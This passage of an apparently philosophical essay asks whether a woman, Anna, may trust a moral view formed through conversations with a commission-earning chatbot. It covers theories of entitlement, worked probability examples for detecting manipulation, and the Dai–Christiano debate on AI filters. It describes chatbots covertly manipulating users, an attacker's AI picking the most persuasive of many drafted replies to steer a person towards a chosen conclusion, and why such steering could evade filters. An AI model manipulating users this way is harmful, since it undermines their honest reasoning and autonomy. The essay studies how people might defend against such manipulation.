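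Anna could also reply that her entitlement survives even then, because nothing can replace moral reflection. If she stops trusting her own judgement, she will have to follow somebody else's, and she will need moral judgement to choose whose. Enoch and Schechter's argument from deliberation supports this reply, and so does the danger that a gaslighter could exploit her self-doubt. But needing a faculty does not make it reliable on a particular occasion. Aisha needed to know whether she had enough fuel, but that did not entitle her to rely on a calculation she might have got wrong because of the thin air.

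The last two responses are compatible if they concern different things. Anna can keep her general entitlement to reflect on moral questions and revise her views, while losing her entitlement to this view about promises until she has examined it again. The discovery about the commission gives her a strong reason to reopen the question of the piano, but almost no reason to doubt that cruelty is wrong, which she believed long before she used the chatbot. If she had discussed every moral question with it since childhood, she could not so easily limit her doubt to her view about promises.

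### Manipulation without any sign

Suppose the company does earn a commission and has trained its chatbot to talk owners into selling, but nothing in the conversation reveals this. Another woman, Ruth, has made a similar promise. She talks with an honest chatbot and reaches the same conclusion as Anna, with the same confidence. Neither woman has any particular reason to suspect manipulation.

On Wright's theory, both women seem entitled to trust that their moral judgement was working properly, since neither has sufficient reason to doubt it and only further moral judgement could check it. This entitlement does not extend to the chatbot, because a more secure check is available. Anna could find out who owns it and compare its factual claims with other sources, just as anyone can compare a dice tipster's predictions with the race results. She therefore needs evidence before she relies on those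 claims. If she learns about the commission, she also loses her entitlement to trust the judgement that it influenced, whereas Ruth keeps hers.

On Burge's theory, the two women may differ from the start. If people have a reliable moral competence, which is controversial, Ruth's view could be warranted because it came from the normal working of that competence. Anna's view would not be warranted if the chatbot had worn her down with flattery until she agreed. She would lack the entitlement even though she could not discover this by reflection and would not be to blame for it.

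The verdict is less clear if the chatbot misled Anna only about facts. Suppose it told her that pianos become worthless after two years without use, and her moral competence then worked perfectly on this false information. Burge holds that a person deceived by a demon keeps her perceptual warrant, and Anna might similarly keep her warrant for judging that it would be wasteful to let a piano become worthless. But she would also need warrant for believing that unused pianos do become worthless, and it is doubtful that she could get it just by taking a chatbot's word.

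Burge's theory better explains what is wrong with Anna's view, since manipulation has cut it off from anything that would make it likely to be true. Wright's theory better explains why she has not been careless. Anna cannot use either theory to determine whether she has been manipulated or is in Ruth's position.

### Why it does not help that the view feels right

Thinking about the promise again and checking whether her new view still seems right would tell Anna little about whether the chatbot manipulated her. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance it did, and that manipulated views feel right as often as honestly formed ones. If her view feels right, the chance that she was manipulated is still 10 per cent. If a skilled manipulator can make views feel right more often than honest reflection does, the feeling is slight evidence of manipulation. If manipulated views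 feel right 90 per cent of the time and honestly formed ones 60 per cent, the chance rises to about 14 per cent.

There is some reason to expect manipulated views to feel right. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) draws on the theory that people constantly monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, and accept it by default when they find none. Hesitation and self-interest normally arouse suspicion. A chatbot may not arouse it, because it is fluent whether or not its answer is correct and has no visible interest in the outcome. Maynard has not tested this hypothesis in an experiment, but it would predict people's failure to notice biased writing assistants.

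The computer engineer Wei Dai has a related worry that human values, like image-recognition programs, may work sensibly only in a limited range of situations. Those programs are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make the program misidentify them. Dai suspects that a powerful AI system could similarly find arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. People do have a safeguard, because quick intuition and careful reasoning can correct each other. But both can go wrong in the same direction, especially when someone wants to believe the conclusion, as Anna might because she could use the money from the piano.

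A judgement that she recorded before the conversations would be a better test. Suppose the record would differ from her present view in 80 per cent of manipulated cases and 20 per cent of honest ones. Among 1,000 people in her position, the results would be as follows:

| | The record differs | The record matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 180 | 720 | 900 |

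If Anna finds a difference, she is one of 260 people, 80 of whom were manipulated, so the chance that she was manipulated rises from 10 to about 31 per cent. If the record matches, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. The record is informative because manipulation changes how often people find a difference, but need not change how often a view feels right to them.

The difference is evidence of manipulation but doesn't prove it, since honest learning also changes people's minds. In this example, most people whose records differ have learned something rather than been manipulated. If manipulated views are right half the time and honest ones 80 per cent of the time, as before, Anna's confidence in her view should fall to about 71 per cent. She should examine the view further but does not have to give it up.

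### Records, other people and arguments

Anna's record would be more useful if she had also written down what would change her mind. Suppose she wrote in January that she would sell the piano if she learned that her grandmother had made her promise only for the sake of future grandchildren. If she has since learned this, her change of view looks honest. If 60 per cent of honest changes would meet a condition that the person had written down beforehand, but only 10 per cent of manipulated ones would, the chance that the chatbot manipulated her would fall from 31 to about 7 per cent. A manipulator who had read her notes could try to convince her that the condition had been met, so she would do better to keep them on paper.

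Anna's old record could also contain the same bias as her present view if she had used a biased writing assistant for years before she wrote it. A match between them would then be little evidence that her present view is unbiased. Even an independent record shows only what she used to think, not whether she was right. The slave-owner could have found that his views matched the diary he kept as a young man.

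She could also ask people whom the chatbot has not influenced. Suppose a friend who has never used it considers the same facts, and would reject her new view in 70 per cent of manipulated cases and 40 per cent of honest ones. If the record has already raised the chance of manipulation to 31 per cent, his rejecting the view would raise it to about 44 per cent, and his accepting it would lower it to about 18 per cent. But if he had spent the week with the same chatbot, he might be just as likely to agree with her in either case, and his agreement would then leave the chance at 31 per cent. The same problem arises when fifty people agree about promises after learning about them from one priest.

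Independent people may become harder to find. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems and their users learn from each other's output, which already makes the ideas available to both more alike. Anna's friend could then share the chatbot's bias without ever using it, because he reads articles that similar systems helped to write. Marchal and colleagues propose to protect people's own abilities with what they call "knowledge sanctuaries". If some groups did part of their moral thinking without AI, outsiders could compare their conclusions with everyone else's. These groups could still have ordinary human prejudices, so a disagreement would be a reason to investigate but would not show which side was right.

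The remaining option is to check the argument itself. Anna could write it out as numbered steps, verify each factual claim from another source, and ask whether the conclusion follows. This does not require her to trust the chatbot, since an argument can be good whoever gives it. The difficulty is partly the time involved. At five minutes per claim, she would need about three hours to check the 37 claims from a 15-minute conversation. If Landes and colleagues are right, people usually check much less than this before they accept advice.

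Anna could check every step in the chatbot's case for selling, find them all true, and still miss something it left out, such as the fact that people value promises partly because they hold when they become inconvenient. She can reduce this risk by asking another person, or a system from a different company, for the best case against selling. The moral steps are harder to check than the factual ones. No proof-checking program can establish that a promise to the dead stops binding when nobody benefits from it, so Anna has to decide that using the same judgment the chatbot may have influenced.

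These checks would be most reliable if their weaknesses were unrelated. To defeat all of them, a manipulator would have to influence Anna's earlier notes, her friend and her choice of sources, which is much harder than influencing one conversation. It would be easier for a company whose system wrote her notes, advised her friend and answered her searches.

### Filters and honest changes of mind

Anna could have another AI system read her messages first and warn her about manipulation. Dai and Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, have debated whether such a filter could protect moral reflection. Dai imagines an attacker who tells an AI assistant to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, over a very long period if necessary, until Christiano adopts some moral theory and starts to spread it. Each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation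 about ethics, and Dai asks how a filter could detect the manipulation.

Dai considers a filter that predicts what each person would naturally say and treats anything surprising as a sign that someone has manipulated the speaker. Suppose Ruth tells her brother about her new view of promises. His filter had not predicted this, so it marks the message as suspect. Her own assistant might warn her beforehand that he will trust her less if she sends it. If everyone used such filters, people would have a reason to keep unexpected moral conclusions to themselves. Moral opinion would then depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people had worked out. A filter trained on respectable opinion in a slave-owning society might well have blocked the first arguments against slavery. Dai adds that people might be unable to repair a bad filter together, because any proposal to change it could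 be part of an attack.

Christiano's filter would examine the likely effects of a message instead of judging whether the speaker seemed like herself. He thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one, so a person whose AI is as capable as the attacker's should be able to predict how the message will affect her. In one version of the attack, the attacker's system drafts several replies that a sincere person might give and always sends the one that will move the reader furthest towards a chosen conclusion. No single reply looks suspicious, but the effects add up. The filter could detect that the errors these replies cause keep favouring the same conclusion.

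In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues built a persuader in which one model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and a second picked the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. This made open-source models about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it added less than a point for models that leading developers had already trained extensively.

Christiano accepts that his filter can examine the replies that the attacker sends but not the ones he discards. It can therefore detect that a conversation keeps moving Anna towards selling, but it may not be able to determine whether someone is selecting the replies or the best reasons favour selling. He thinks this problem arises only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and Anna and her AI do not. Dai is less optimistic about moral questions. He thinks a person and her AI could both miss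 a subtle philosophical mistake, because nobody yet understands which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy.

The filter would be another AI system that Anna had to trust. She could test it on cases of fraud or flattery where people agree about the answer, but its performance on disputed moral arguments would be much harder to assess. If the company that sold the piano chatbot also supplied the filter, she would have little reason to use it.

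Anna could avoid the problem by refusing to listen to anyone, but Dai doubts that he could work out his own values without talking to other people. Someone who is certain that his morality is complete loses nothing, by his own standards, by blocking every challenge to it, but anyone who thinks she still has a lot to learn has to stay open, which makes her easier to corrupt. Anna can at least be wary of any view whose advocates tell her to stop listening to its critics, as the cult's founder told his followers, though a careful manipulator would leave that instruction out.

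Christiano suggests putting off the hardest moral questions until the fastest technological change is over. In the meantime, people could tell their AI systems not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He worries that people will keep arguing online anyway and leave themselves open to manipulation. Postponement, like Nguyen's advice to act with restraint, works better for a decision about a piano than for one about a colleague who may be hurting someone.
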